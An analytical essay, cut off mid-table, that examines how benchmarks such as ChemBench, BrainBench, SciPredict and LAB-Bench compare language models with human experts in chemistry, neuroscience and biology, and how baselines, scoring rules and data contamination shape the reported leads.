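Sixteen of the 19 volunteers described their background. Thirteen were PhD students with a master's degree, two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral job, and one had a bachelor's degree. The analysis excluded anyone with less than two years' experience since their first university chemistry course. In the university's press release, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, Körner called the group "experienced experts". Jablonka's description, "chemistry PhD students", is more accurate. He found them by inviting colleagues, so they probably resemble one department more than the profession as a whole. That matters more than their number, since 19 people are enough to estimate an average to within about 5 points if their scores have the spread assumed earlier.

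The main article does not list the volunteers' specialties, mention any payment or prize, or report how long they spent. The volunteers "answered all the questions in this subset", which could mean that each person answered every question or that the group divided them up. If each chemist answered all 236, the test would have taken about 20 hours at five minutes a question, and some of them probably hurried. If they divided the questions up, the best chemist may have had an easier selection than the others. The volunteers could not skip a question, so anyone who was stuck had to answer anyway.

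### Specialists tested on everything

Chemists specialise early, so someone finishing a PhD on polymers may not have thought about toxicology or inorganic analysis since their exams, if they ever studied them. ChemBench averages a chemist's score over all these topics.

Suppose the test has eight topics of equal size, and each chemist scores 70% in their own topic and 30% in each of the other seven, for an average of 35%. A model that scores 64% in every topic beats each chemist by 29 points overall but trails them by 6 points in their own topic. These hypothetical chemists fit the likely ChemBench scores as well as chemists who score 35% in every topic. The article doesn't report chemists' results within their own specialty, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth. BrainBench, a neuroscience test, recorded how well each expert knew the topic, which allows a direct check.

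Models and chemists are hard to compare topic by topic on ChemBench because the human scores by topic appear only on a radar chart. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported from the preprint that models beat chemists in every topic area, but the published article claims this only for "many topics". Models' scores vary a lot by topic. In Acharya and colleagues' results for the full set, they run from 93% in general chemistry through 59% in analytical chemistry to 42% in toxicity and safety. Another model, o4-mini, got 47.6% on toxicity and safety in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Chemists presumably find general chemistry easier too, so these scores don't show where the models' lead is largest.

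### The regulation exam

The article gives scores for both the models and the human experts on one group of questions, which cover Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance. The ordinance restricts the sale of dangerous substances, and people who want to supply them may have to pass an exam on the rules. On a sample from the exam's question bank, GPT-4 scored 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the human experts 3%.

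The 68-point gap is measured against a baseline of 3% for people who have not read the rules. Chemists do not learn this rulebook as part of chemistry, and anyone who sits the real exam studies for it first. The models were probably trained on the rules or something close to them.

The chemists' 3% is also far below what blind guessing gets on ordinary four-option questions, probably because a question can have several right options and the solver has to tick all of them and no others. With five options there are 31 possible combinations, so ticking boxes at random would score about 3% too.

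These questions probably account for only a small part of the overall gap. Suppose they made up a tenth of the subset, and o1-preview matched GPT-4's 71% on them. Removing them would lower o1-preview's score from 64% to about 63% and raise the human score from 35% to about 39%, so the lead would fall from 29 points to 25. It is more worrying that a milder version of the same problem could affect every other topic that a volunteer had never studied.

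Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, cite the exam scores, 71% for GPT-4 and 61% for Claude, as the models' scores on ChemBench as a whole.

A model with a good exam score could still be unreliable on chemical safety. When the team asked GPT-4 about the safety profiles of compounds, it got one question right and six wrong. Its stated confidence was 1 out of 5 for the right answer and averaged 4 for the wrong ones.

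### Advantages on the human side

The volunteers saw molecules as drawings, which is how chemists usually represent them. The models got them as SMILES, a text notation computers often use to store molecules, in which ethanol is CCO.

This matters most for questions about shape and symmetry. One type involves predicting how many signals a molecule would produce in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that distinguishes atoms by their surroundings. For example, para-xylene, a benzene ring with a methyl group at each end, has ten hydrogen atoms but gives only two hydrogen signals, because the six on the methyl groups are equivalent and so are the four on the ring. A chemist can see this from the drawing, but in the SMILES string, Cc1ccc(C)cc1, the two methyl groups look different and the symmetry isn't marked. o1-preview got 22% of these signal-counting questions right.

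The volunteers could also use web search and chemistry software on part of the subset, though they couldn't ask other people or a language model. Most of the models had no tools. Having tools probably helped the chemists with facts that are listed in databases such as PubChem but seldom appear in papers. The team tested PaperQA2, which searches the scientific literature, and found that searching papers did not fix the models' weakness on such questions. Some models also lost points by refusing to answer questions about substances such as cyanides.

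Removing these advantages would widen the models' lead, but we can't tell by how much because the main article does not report the chemists' scores with and without tools.

### All-or-nothing scoring

ChemBench gives no credit for partly correct answers. The rule applies equally to models and chemists, but it can turn a modest difference in knowledge into a large difference in scores.

Suppose a question has five options, any number of which may be right. A solver who judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. A solver who judges each option correctly 80% of the time gets it right 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. The first solver scores almost twice as high as the second, the ratio that made ChemBench famous, although they differ by only 10 percentage points on each option.

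The article doesn't say how many questions in the subset work this way, so the scoring rule may explain much of the ratio or only a little. Partial credit would not necessarily be fairer, because a chemist who remembers only four of the five substances that must not go into a reactor has still made a dangerous mistake. But under this rule, twice the score can be far from twice the knowledge.

### Evidence that the models were not reasoning

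Mirza and colleagues checked whether models did worse on more complex molecules. A model that works through a structure atom by atom should make more mistakes as molecules get larger and more intricate. The team found no correlation between accuracy and measures of complexity, and suggested that the models relied instead on a molecule's similarity to their training data. The models also did better on textbook questions than on some of the generated ones.

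Both results suggest that the models relied on recall, as does the 22% on NMR signals. But most of the models in the study answered without first writing out their reasoning at length. Models that do so got quite different results on a later test.

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, built ChemIQ, a set of 816 questions about the structures of organic molecules. A program generates the questions, so the team can replace them if they leak. None of the questions is multiple choice, so a model can't find the answer by elimination. The tasks include counting carbon atoms, finding the shortest path between two atoms, naming a molecule, predicting the product of a reaction and working out a structure from NMR data.

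Models without extended reasoning scored 3% to 7%, while reasoning models scored 50% to 57%. Unlike the models in ChemBench, the reasoning models did worse on larger molecules when they had to match the atoms in two descriptions of the same molecule. We would expect this if they were working through the structure.

The models also took shortcuts. The same molecule can have many SMILES strings (ethanol is also OCC), and chemistry software picks one as the standard form. On the shortest-path task, the position of the atoms in a standard string often reveals the distance between them. When the team used randomly chosen strings instead, o3-mini's score fell by about 40 points.

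That weakness did not last long. In Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, Runcie reported that GPT-5 made one mistake in 108 shortest-path questions, including those with random strings, and scored 70.2% overall. But it solved only three of the 50 hardest NMR problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten.

Format also affected the scores. DeepSeek R1's score rose from 24% to 50% after the team wrote a program to find its answers in badly formatted replies. Letting o4-mini run code raised its score from 52% to 66%.

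ChemIQ has no expert baseline. Runcie and colleagues thought one would offer little insight, because counting carbons is trivial for chemists and they rarely name large molecules by hand. The naming task also shows how quickly a test without tools can stop being useful. GPT-5 can name only 43.5% of the molecules in a related benchmark, but in *NISPO*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) had a GPT-5.5 agent write a naming program over 40 days, with a human setting its goals. The program produced valid names for 98.1% of 103 million molecules.

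### What newer models recall and what they predict

Results from 2026 confirm that models recall a lot of chemistry. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 models for measured or calculated properties of molecules and compared their answers with the published values digit by digit. A good chemist can roughly estimate a solubility but can't deduce its third significant figure, which is usually within the measurement error, so matching that digit consistently is evidence of recall. On one dataset, one model's typical error was 0.02 kcal/mol, although most of the measurements have an assumed uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol.

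The team found significant recall in 89 of 264 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 47 when the models reasoned as little as possible. Working for longer can therefore help a model remember as well as reason. Busch and colleagues think ChemBench's results fit recall better than reasoning, though they did not test its questions.

Good scores on questions about molecules don't carry over to predicting whether a reaction will work. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) gave twelve models the ingredients and conditions of reactions and had them predict which had worked. The results came from their company's laboratory and were unpublished, so the models could not have seen them. A simple statistical model trained on the laboratory's own data beat all twelve on every type of reaction but one, where only Claude Opus 5 did better. When two reactions differed only in the catalyst,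 no model was significantly better than chance at picking the one that worked. The test does not show that models trail chemists at this task, because no chemists took it and the statistical model had the advantage of learning from the same laboratory.

In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how models predict a molecule's properties. They gave a model a known molecule and a change to its structure, then asked about the resulting molecule. In a separate check, models worked out the new structure 86% to 100% of the time. But on two tests of drug activity, when Claude Opus 4.8 was also told whether the original molecule was active, it gave the same answer for the new one, so it was right every time the two behaved alike and wrong every time they didn't. Similar molecules often do behave alike, and a chemist might well have used the same rule, but the team had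 chosen the examples so that it failed half the time. Even when given the new molecule directly, the models mostly scored at or below chance.

### Chemistry students on harder questions

Two other tests compare models with chemistry students, on problems closer to their coursework. SUPERChem, made at Peking University, has 500 multi-step reasoning problems drawn from unpublished exams and adapted research papers. Its human baseline comes from second-year chemistry majors working without books. ChemInsight has 203 free-form questions, mostly in organic chemistry, and its experts are chemistry majors at leading universities.

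| Test | Students | Model | Model's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SUPERChem, first results | 40.3% | GPT-5: 38.5% | −2 points |
| SUPERChem, text only, March 2026 | 40.3% | Gemini 3 Pro: 63.2% | 23 points |
| ChemInsight | 36.3% | Gemini 3 Pro: 27.8% | −9 points |

The March 2026 score comes from Wizwand's *Chemistry Reasoning on SUPERChem text only*, a site that collects benchmark results.

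GPT-5 is a much stronger model than o1-preview, yet it only matched second-year students on SUPERChem, while o1-preview scored almost twice as high on ChemBench as the best of 19 chemists, most of whom were more senior than those students. The difference must come largely from the questions and how well they suited the people answering them. Gemini 3 Pro is well ahead of students on one test and behind them on the other.

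ChemInsight's result may be unfair to models. Many answers have to be in SMILES, and differences on those questions explain about 82% of the variation in the models' overall scores. Under the grading instructions, a written answer also gets no credit if it includes ideas found in neither the question nor the reference answer, even if those ideas are true. Hu and colleagues don't say how many chemists took the test, or whether the chemists also had to write SMILES and were marked by the same grader. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested, was a year old when the paper came out.

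### The lead that remains

The ChemBench survey shows that in 2024, o1-preview could correctly answer more questions from across chemistry than any of 19 people, most of them PhD students, even though the people had drawings and some access to databases. Dropping the regulation exam would probably reduce that lead by only a few points, and models have improved a lot since. The survey did not test whether o1-preview could beat a toxicologist at toxicology or an analytical chemist at NMR.

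Jablonka argued that he would try everything to recruit a student who did twice as well as the others on exams, so perhaps chemists should be equally eager to use these models. The inference is reasonable for students, because someone who has learned enough chemistry to excel in exams has usually picked up other skills too. Mirza and colleagues themselves doubt that exams are as good a guide to the abilities of systems that can absorb vast amounts of text. A student with o1-preview's exam results would have got into most research groups, but the model correctly counted the signals in an NMR spectrum only about one time in five.

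## BrainBench: choosing the real result of a neuroscience study

A team led by researchers at University College London built BrainBench. Its experts rated their own knowledge of the topic after each question, which provides some of the evidence that ChemBench lacks about how well the questions matched the experts' fields. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) also drew a bolder conclusion, that models are better than neuroscientists at predicting what experiments will find. Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans* repeated the claim that models can forecast scientific outcomes "with superhuman accuracy".

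### How people and models took the test

Each question starts from an abstract that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. A neuroscientist on the team wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different main result. The new version might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" throughout. It had to misstate the experiment's findings without contradicting itself. The test-taker picks the real abstract, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Neuroscientists wrote the 200 questions that produced the main results, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

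The experts saw the two sets of alternative words in different colours and clicked on one. The models did not have to answer anything. The team gave a model each version separately and measured its perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens)).

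If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer.

A tiny difference in perplexity can decide the model's answer. Suppose the real version of a 300-token abstract has a perplexity of 10, and the altered version changes one word. The model gives the original word a probability of 30% and its replacement 20%. If nothing else changes, the altered version has a perplexity of 10.01, and the model gets the question right.

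Luo and colleagues chose this method because asking a model for its answer in words may be less reliable. The method also keeps models from losing points for misreading the instructions or getting the format wrong, whereas a tired expert can still lose points by clicking carelessly. It requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so the team tested 15 open models from 2022 and 2023, all of them versions of Llama 2, Falcon, Galactica and Mistral. Versions tuned for conversation scored 2 to 4 points lower than the base versions.

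### The experts and the gap

The team recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. It dropped 31 for failing attention checks, never using the rating sliders, or admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 had an average of ten years' experience in the field and included 51 doctoral students, 43 postdocs and 43 faculty or academic staff. This panel was much larger and more senior than ChemBench's. Fatigue was probably also less of a problem than in ChemBench, because each person answered only nine questions, six of them from the main set. After exclusions, the team had 1,011 answers to the main questions, or about five per question.

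The models averaged 81.4% and the experts 63.4%, a gap of 18 points. Every model outscored the experts' average. The published confidence interval for the gap, 17 to 20 points, accounts only for differences between the 15 models. Uncertainty from the choice of questions and the limited number of expert answers widens the margin of error to roughly ±6 points, but the models still have a clear lead.

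The models' lead would be smaller against the combined answers of several experts. A majority vote of five of these experts would be right about 74% of the time if their errors were independent. The human answers are public, so anyone could calculate the actual figure.

### What field match was worth

When the team counted only answers in the top 20% of self-rated expertise for the question, the experts' score rose to 66.2%, closing 2.8 points of the 18-point gap with the models. After correcting for chance, the scores are about 63% for the models, 27% for all expert answers and 32% for the top 20%, so the gap shrinks from 36 points to 30.

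The top 20% is only about 200 answers, so the 66.2% has a margin of error of about ±6.5 points. The benefit of field match could be zero or as much as 9 points. Even with a 9-point benefit, these experts would be about 9 points behind the models.

A more serious limitation is that few of these people claimed to be specialists in the topic. According to the supplement to the preprint of *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), about four-fifths of answers came from people who rated their expertise at around 50 or lower on a scale that went up to 100. The team also discarded answers from anyone who recognised the study, which is right for a test of prediction but probably removed some of the closest specialists. BrainBench therefore shows that moderate familiarity with a topic helps a little, but not how well someone who had spent ten years on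 the same circuit would do.

Still, the BrainBench results show no sign of the pattern that seemed possible for ChemBench, where hypothetical chemists scored 70% on their own topic and 30% on others. Expertise may help less on this kind of test, because even a specialist who knows the established facts of a field can be wrong about what a new experiment will show.

### Had the models seen the answers?

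A model that had trained on the real abstract would rate it as less surprising than the altered one, whatever it had learned about neuroscience. The training data for Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon ended in 2022, before the journal published any of these abstracts. Mistral's cut-off date is unknown. But researchers often post a preprint long before the journal version, so some of the results could have been in the training data. The team checked for this in three ways.

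The first used zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. The size of the compressed file depends only on how repetitive the text is. The team divided this size by the model's perplexity. A high ratio means that a passage is hard to compress but unsurprising to the model, perhaps because the model has memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any large collection of web text, showed signs of memorisation, but BrainBench abstracts did not.

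However, neither did papers that were definitely in the training data. Galactica's developers disclosed what they trained it on, and the ratios for papers inside and outside that set overlapped heavily. Luo and colleagues suspect that models store scientific papers as general patterns rather than word for word. They may be right, but the overlap also means that the check can't detect a paper that appeared only once in the training data. One appearance could be enough to change which of two abstracts a model chooses. In the example above, raising one word's probability from 20% to 30% changed the perplexity by about 0.1%, far too little to show up in the ratio.

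The second check compared abstracts from early and late 2023. Earlier papers are more likely to have had a preprint in the training data, so leakage should make them easier. For the three largest models, the correlations between publication date and difficulty were 0.00, −0.03 and 0.03. This is evidence against a leak that mostly affected the early papers. The check would not detect a leak that affected the whole year evenly, and with 200 questions it could also miss a true correlation of about 0.1. A journal's publication date is also only a rough guide to when a preprint appeared.

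The third check is much stronger. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained GPT-2, a small, old type of model, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The data contained no preprints and none of the BrainBench abstracts, so the model could not have seen the answers. The smallest version scored 63%, level with the experts, and the largest scored 72%.

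| Test-taker | Parameters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, neuroscience papers only | 124 million | 63% |
| GPT-2 large, neuroscience papers only | 774 million | 72% |
| TinyLlama, base version | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 main models | 7 to 180 billion | 81.4% |
| Experts | | 63.4% |

About half of the 18-point lead is therefore possible without any leaked answers. The check doesn't directly test the other half, which comes from larger models whose training data is much less transparent. Those models might do better because they are larger and were trained on more text, as the preprint suggests, or partly because their training data included some of the preprints. Phi-3's score is harder to interpret because Microsoft released the model in April 2024, after all the abstracts were public.

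Outsiders can't run most of these checks on closed models, including the leading commercial ones. Calculating perplexity requires the probability of each token, which companies' interfaces typically withhold, as Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *SciPredict*. Without those probabilities, outsiders also can't repeat the main BrainBench experiment on these models unless they change how it determines the models' answers. Nor can they retrain the models on known data. Anyone could run the date check, which needs only a list of right and wrong answers, but it would probably miss most realistic leaks.

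### Is picking the real abstract a prediction?

Apart from an adjustment for length, choosing the abstract with lower perplexity means choosing the results to which the model assigns a higher probability, given the background and methods. Let M be the background and methods, which are the same in both versions, and R the results. The probability of the whole abstract is P(M) × P(R | M), and P(M) cancels out when we compare the two versions.

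R contains more than the altered words. Scientists write abstracts after they know how the experiment turned out, so the unaltered findings and the conclusion can hint at the missing result. The team instructed GPT-4 to make changes that nobody could work out from the rest of the abstract, and listed edits that contradict the conclusion among GPT-4's common mistakes. But it is hard to remove every hint from a paragraph written to explain a particular finding.

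The preprint's supplement has some evidence of this. For each pair of abstracts, the team recorded which version one model, Mistral 7B, favoured at the first altered word and at the end. In more than half of the abstracts, it was right at the first altered word and stayed right. In 20% of cases, by the preprint's count, it started wrong and ended right. In those cases, the deciding information came after the first altered result, in text that wouldn't exist before the experiment.

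The team also gave models only the sentences with altered results, and scores fell sharply. Luo and colleagues concluded that models combine information from across the abstract, including the methods. The drop shows that models use the rest of the abstract, but it doesn't show whether the methods helped, because the test also removed the other findings and the conclusion. Some of the benefit came from having any neuroscience text. When the team mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, models did worse than with the real abstract but better than with no context.

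A score above 50% on the altered sentence alone would mean that its wording contains a clue, such as a slightly awkward phrase. It would not show that models use the clue in the full test, a limit of all such tests that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. The models' lead was smaller on the questions that GPT-4 wrote, according to Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. Perhaps this is because a neuroscientist's edits stand out to a language model more than another model's edits do, although the two sets of questions may differ in other ways.

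### Patterns rather than reasoning

Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as models ten or more times their size. We might expect the larger models to do better if the test depended on working through the logic of an experiment. Luo, Sun and Love suggest that statistical patterns in the neuroscience literature may explain the scores without general reasoning ability. The main paper similarly suggests that neuroscience results may depend on many weak and noisy signals, in which case reasoning step by step would not help much. Relying on patterns would still count as prediction, as it does in weather and election forecasting.

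The hard questions also differed between models and experts. The correlation between a model's difficulty ranking and the experts' was 0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between two models. Noise explains some of the low correlation with experts, because five answers per question give a poor estimate of how hard each question is for them. If experts' true success rates varied between questions with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, a real correlation of 0.2 would be measured as roughly 0.15. The models' ranking may partly reflect how many words an editor changed, since that affects the difference in perplexity.

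The disagreement is useful. Yáñez and colleagues combined the answers of experts and three Llama 2 models on the GPT-4 questions, giving more weight to confident answers. Adding a human improved every team of models, and pairing a model with a human worked better than pairing it with a second model. Without this weighting, adding a human no longer reliably helped. The experts were worse on average, but they knew some things that the models did not, and their confidence was a reasonable guide to those cases.

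Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 on neuroscience papers with every character in reverse order, so that "neuron" became "noruen", and tested it on BrainBench abstracts reversed the same way. These models did as well as those trained on normal text, and the largest outscored the experts. The researchers warned against treating a model's success with language as evidence that it processes language as people do.

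Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, later corrected two errors in this study and trained 27 new models. The original models lacked a marker for the start of the text, and the forward and backward versions split words into different tokens, so the comparison between them wasn't exact. The new forward and backward models again did equally well on BrainBench. In the original study, backward models agreed less with the experts about which questions were hard, but this difference disappeared in the new models, with correlations of 0.12 for forward models and 0.10 for backward ones.

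The new study also proved that this result should be expected. By the chain rule of probability, P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B), and the same holds for any number of tokens in any order. A model that had learned the true probabilities would therefore give an abstract the same perplexity in either direction. The backward models read from the conclusion to the background, yet get the same score. A high BrainBench score shows that a model can tell which results fit a study, but not that it worked forward from the methods to the result, as a scientist planning an experiment has to do.

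### A test without the abstract

Sehwag and colleagues, mostly at the company Scale AI, built a test closer to that situation. SciPredict has 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, taken from papers published after March 2025. The team says this is later than the models' training data. Test-takers see the set-up and what the researchers measured, but not the write-up of the results. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, and the others ask for a free-form answer or a number. For the human baseline, the team matched experts to 33 subfields. Three-quarters of the experts had doctorates.

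The experts scored about 20% and the 15 models between 14% and 26%. The best model's 6-point lead is about as large as the margin of error. All of these scores are low, since someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got everything else wrong would score about 10% to 13%. When the team turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones, almost every type of model did worse, so the answer options had helped the models here too.

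On SciPredict, experts were much better than models at knowing when they could predict an outcome. They were right about 80% of the time on outcomes they rated as highly predictable and 5% of the time on those they rated as impossible to predict without an experiment. Models were right about 20% of the time at every rating. But on BrainBench, models were more accurate when the difference in perplexity was larger. The two findings are compatible because SciPredict used models' written confidence ratings, which may be less informative than their internal probabilities.

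SciPredict tested far stronger models than the BrainBench study did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but their lead over experts was smaller. These models are no longer the latest. The two studies' questions are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that much of the BrainBench lead depends on having a finished abstract to judge.

### How much of the lead holds up

The strictest comparison in BrainBench is between the large GPT-2 model, which could not have seen the answers, and the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable. The model leads by 72% to 66.2%, with a margin of error of about ±9 points, so the two could be equal. This is a harsh test of the models because it replaces all the strong ones with a tiny one. Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon were trained before the abstracts came out, and some preprints leaking into their training data would probably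 not account for their whole lead. If preprints added little, the lead over the better-matched experts is about 15 points.

The models' lead on BrainBench is in recognising which of two written-up results is real. Showing that models forecast experiments better than neuroscientists would require a test using results that nobody has written up yet. SciPredict comes closest to such a test, and both the models and the experts were usually wrong on it.

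## LAB-Bench: research tasks in biology and their harder successor

LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) tests the small practical tasks that take up much of a biologist's working day, such as finding a number in a paper, reading a figure, editing a DNA sequence or working out why an experiment failed. FutureHouse, the non-profit that later audited Humanity's Last Exam, released it in July 2024. Biologists outscored the models on almost all of it at the time, but models have since overtaken them on several parts. Both leads need correcting, because the biologists had better tools in 2024 and often didn't try very hard on the hardest questions, where models have since passed them.

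### Eight kinds of task

Rodriques (2024), in *LAB-Bench*, announced 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories:

| Category | What the test-taker does | Needs tools? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LitQA2 | Finds a result in the research literature | Often |
| SuppQA | Finds a detail in a paper's supplementary files | Often |
| DbQA | Looks up entries in biological databases | Often |
| SeqQA | Analyses or changes DNA and protein sequences | Often |
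| FigQA | Interprets a scientific figure | No |
| TableQA | Interprets a table | No |
| ProtocolQA | Corrects a faulty laboratory protocol | No |
| Cloning Scenarios | Works through a multi-step DNA cloning problem | Often |

The team chose multiple choice because it did not trust models to grade free-form answers in most of these categories.

Rodriques argued that matching humans in every category is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be a useful scientific collaborator. He made a stronger claim about the 41 cloning questions, that a model with high accuracy on them would probably be useful to molecular biologists. He offered no evidence that accuracy on these questions predicts usefulness in real work.

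### Software for the biologists, none for the models

In the 2024 comparison, the biologists could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. A typical sequence task is to calculate what share of the letters in a DNA strand are G or C. A biologist can get the answer by pasting the sequence into a program, but a model without tools has to count the letters itself, and there may be thousands. Rodriques attributed the models' low scores in LitQA2, SuppQA, DbQA and SeqQA partly to this difference, and expected that models with the right tools might outscore the humans in some of them.

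The biologists also led in the three categories that need no tools, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on TableQA, the models' only win. On FigQA, people did well, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance. Tools might explain the experts' lead on databases and sequences, but they don't explain their lead in reading figures and correcting protocols.

Models have since gained tools and become much better at reading images. In *LABBench2*, the paper on the test's successor, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) cite several cases of models nearly reaching the maximum score or beating humans in LAB-Bench categories. In their own experiments, searching the web and running code raised scores considerably on literature and sequence tasks, but database questions stayed among the hardest even with tools. They also say that models have passed the human level on the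 original cloning questions, citing a report by the monitoring group Concordia AI and an Anthropic system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), but they don't repeat the scores.

According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, AI companies also use ProtocolQA, SeqQA, FigQA and the cloning questions to assess whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons. If the human baseline is too low, a model looks more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is.

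### An expert baseline from people who gave up

Cloning here means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier that bacteria then copy, often a small ring of DNA called a plasmid. The biologist has to choose enzymes that cut in the right places, check that the pieces will join, and predict the finished product. The team expected each question to take a trained molecular biologist at least 10 minutes, so all 41 would take at least nearly seven hours.

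Rodriques reported that the human evaluators often did not find these questions worth their time. He warned that their score might be "unreasonably low" for trained molecular biologists.

The effect of low effort is easy to estimate for someone who guesses after giving up. Let e be the share of questions the expert works on properly, k the expert's accuracy on those, and g the guessing rate. Then

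score = e × k + (1 − e) × g.

In a hypothetical example, experts score 60% on four-option questions and a model later scores 70%. If the experts guessed blindly on 22% of the questions, they must have answered about 70% of the rest correctly, which matches the model's score. But people tend to give up on the hardest questions, so even with full effort the experts would probably have got fewer than 70% of the guessed questions right, and the model would then keep some of its lead.

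Rodriques concluded that a human baseline may stop being meaningful for harder tasks, which seems too pessimistic. Molecular biologists plan real clonings carefully because a mistake can waste days of work. The evaluators had no such reason to be careful, and 41 long questions are a lot for anyone to answer. Asking fewer questions and paying evaluators for their hours would probably have produced a usable baseline.

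### How declining to answer can raise a score

Test-takers on LAB-Bench can decline a question, so they can be scored on accuracy, the share of all questions they get right, or on precision, the share they get right among those they answer. Some models couldn't work out the answer to any of the cloning questions, but Rodriques noticed that they still had above-chance precision because they declined the hard ones and guessed on the easier ones.

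Suppose a model faces 40 questions with four options each. On 20 of them, it can easily rule out two wrong options, so a guess is right half the time. On the other 20, it can't rule out any.

| | Answers all 40 | Declines the 20 hard ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected correct answers | 15 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 25% |
| Precision | 37.5% | 50% |

When the model skips the hard questions, it gets five fewer correct answers, but its precision rises by 12.5 percentage points. Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem, because it turns a precision of 50% into 33%, which implies that the model can identify a third of the answers without guessing, when it can't identify any.

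Precision is still worth reporting, because a research assistant that declines a question it can't answer is more useful than one that makes up an answer, but it must be reported with the share of questions answered. The only human score that a model beat in 2024 was for precision on TableQA.

The choice of measure also affects the cloning baseline. Skipping tedious questions lowers a biologist's accuracy but not necessarily their precision, which may even rise if the skipped questions were the hardest. Clicking on any option just to finish lowers both. Rodriques did not specify which the evaluators did, so it is hard to tell whether their precision is a fairer baseline than their accuracy.

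### What the private questions can detect

FutureHouse published 80% of LAB-Bench and withheld the other 20%, about 491 questions, to check for contamination. If the two sets are equally hard, a model should score about the same on both unless it has trained on the public questions, which should raise its score on those.

How large a leak this can reveal depends on the number of questions. For a model whose true accuracy is p, the difference between its scores on n₁ public and n₂ private questions has a margin of error of

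1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

For the whole test and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the check would find a leak that raised scores by 10 points. The check is much weaker for single categories. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If these are the whole public part, FutureHouse holds about 27 more, and the margin of error is 19 points. If FutureHouse also split the 41 cloning questions 80 to 20, the margin for those is about 35 points, and a model could have memorised many of the public ones without the comparison showing it. Laurent and colleagues do not report such a comparison in their main article.

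Keeping the questions private also protects only against leaks of the questions themselves. Every ProtocolQA question is based on a published protocol, which a model may have trained on even if nobody outside FutureHouse has seen the question.

### Remembering a protocol or finding the fault

The writer of a ProtocolQA question introduces a serious error into a common published protocol. The question describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. For example, a common heat-shock protocol for getting DNA into bacteria warms the cells to 42 °C for less than a minute. An invented question might change this to 60 °C and report that no colonies grew. A biologist can reason that 60 °C would kill most of the cells, but a model that has memorized the protocol can change the temperature back to 42 °C without any reasoning about why nothing grew.

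Remembering the 42 °C is useful, but it isn't evidence that a model can find out why an experiment failed. Laboratories often adapt their protocols, and a model can't compare an in-house procedure with an original it has never seen.

Leaving out the failed result and asking only which step looks wrong would help separate recall from diagnosis. A model that does just as well without the failed result is not using that result to diagnose the problem. It would also help to add harmless changes to the protocol, such as spinning a sample for 12 minutes instead of 10. A model that compares the text with a remembered original should flag these changes about as often as the damaging error, whereas one that reasons from the failed result should ignore them.

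A third way is to compare published protocols with unpublished ones. A lower score on the unpublished ones is not enough to demonstrate recall, because they might simply be harder. Scientists who take both tests can provide the correction. With M for the model's scores and E for the experts',

recall effect = (M on published − M on unpublished) − (E on published − E on unpublished).

If recall helps the model more than it helps the scientists, the result should be positive. OpenAI has published most of the numbers needed for this calculation, because it gave a version of ProtocolQA to both scientists and models.

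### Scientists tested without options

Researchers had tested models, but not experts, on GPQA without answer options. OpenAI did test experts this way on ProtocolQA. It turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, gives their median score as 42% and their "consensus" score as 54%.

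It is unclear what the 54% measures. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) still called it a consensus score, which normally means a score for the panel's combined answers. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months later, describes the same 54% as the 80th percentile of the experts, a score that about four of the 19 would have reached. Both descriptions are plausible. If the scientists' scores follow a bell curve, a median of 42% and an 80th percentile of 54% imply a standard deviation of about 14 points, which is not unusual for such a panel. OpenAI has not explained the change, and its system cards do not state how long the scientists had, what they could look up, or how closely the protocols matched their fields.

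| Test-taker | Date | Score |
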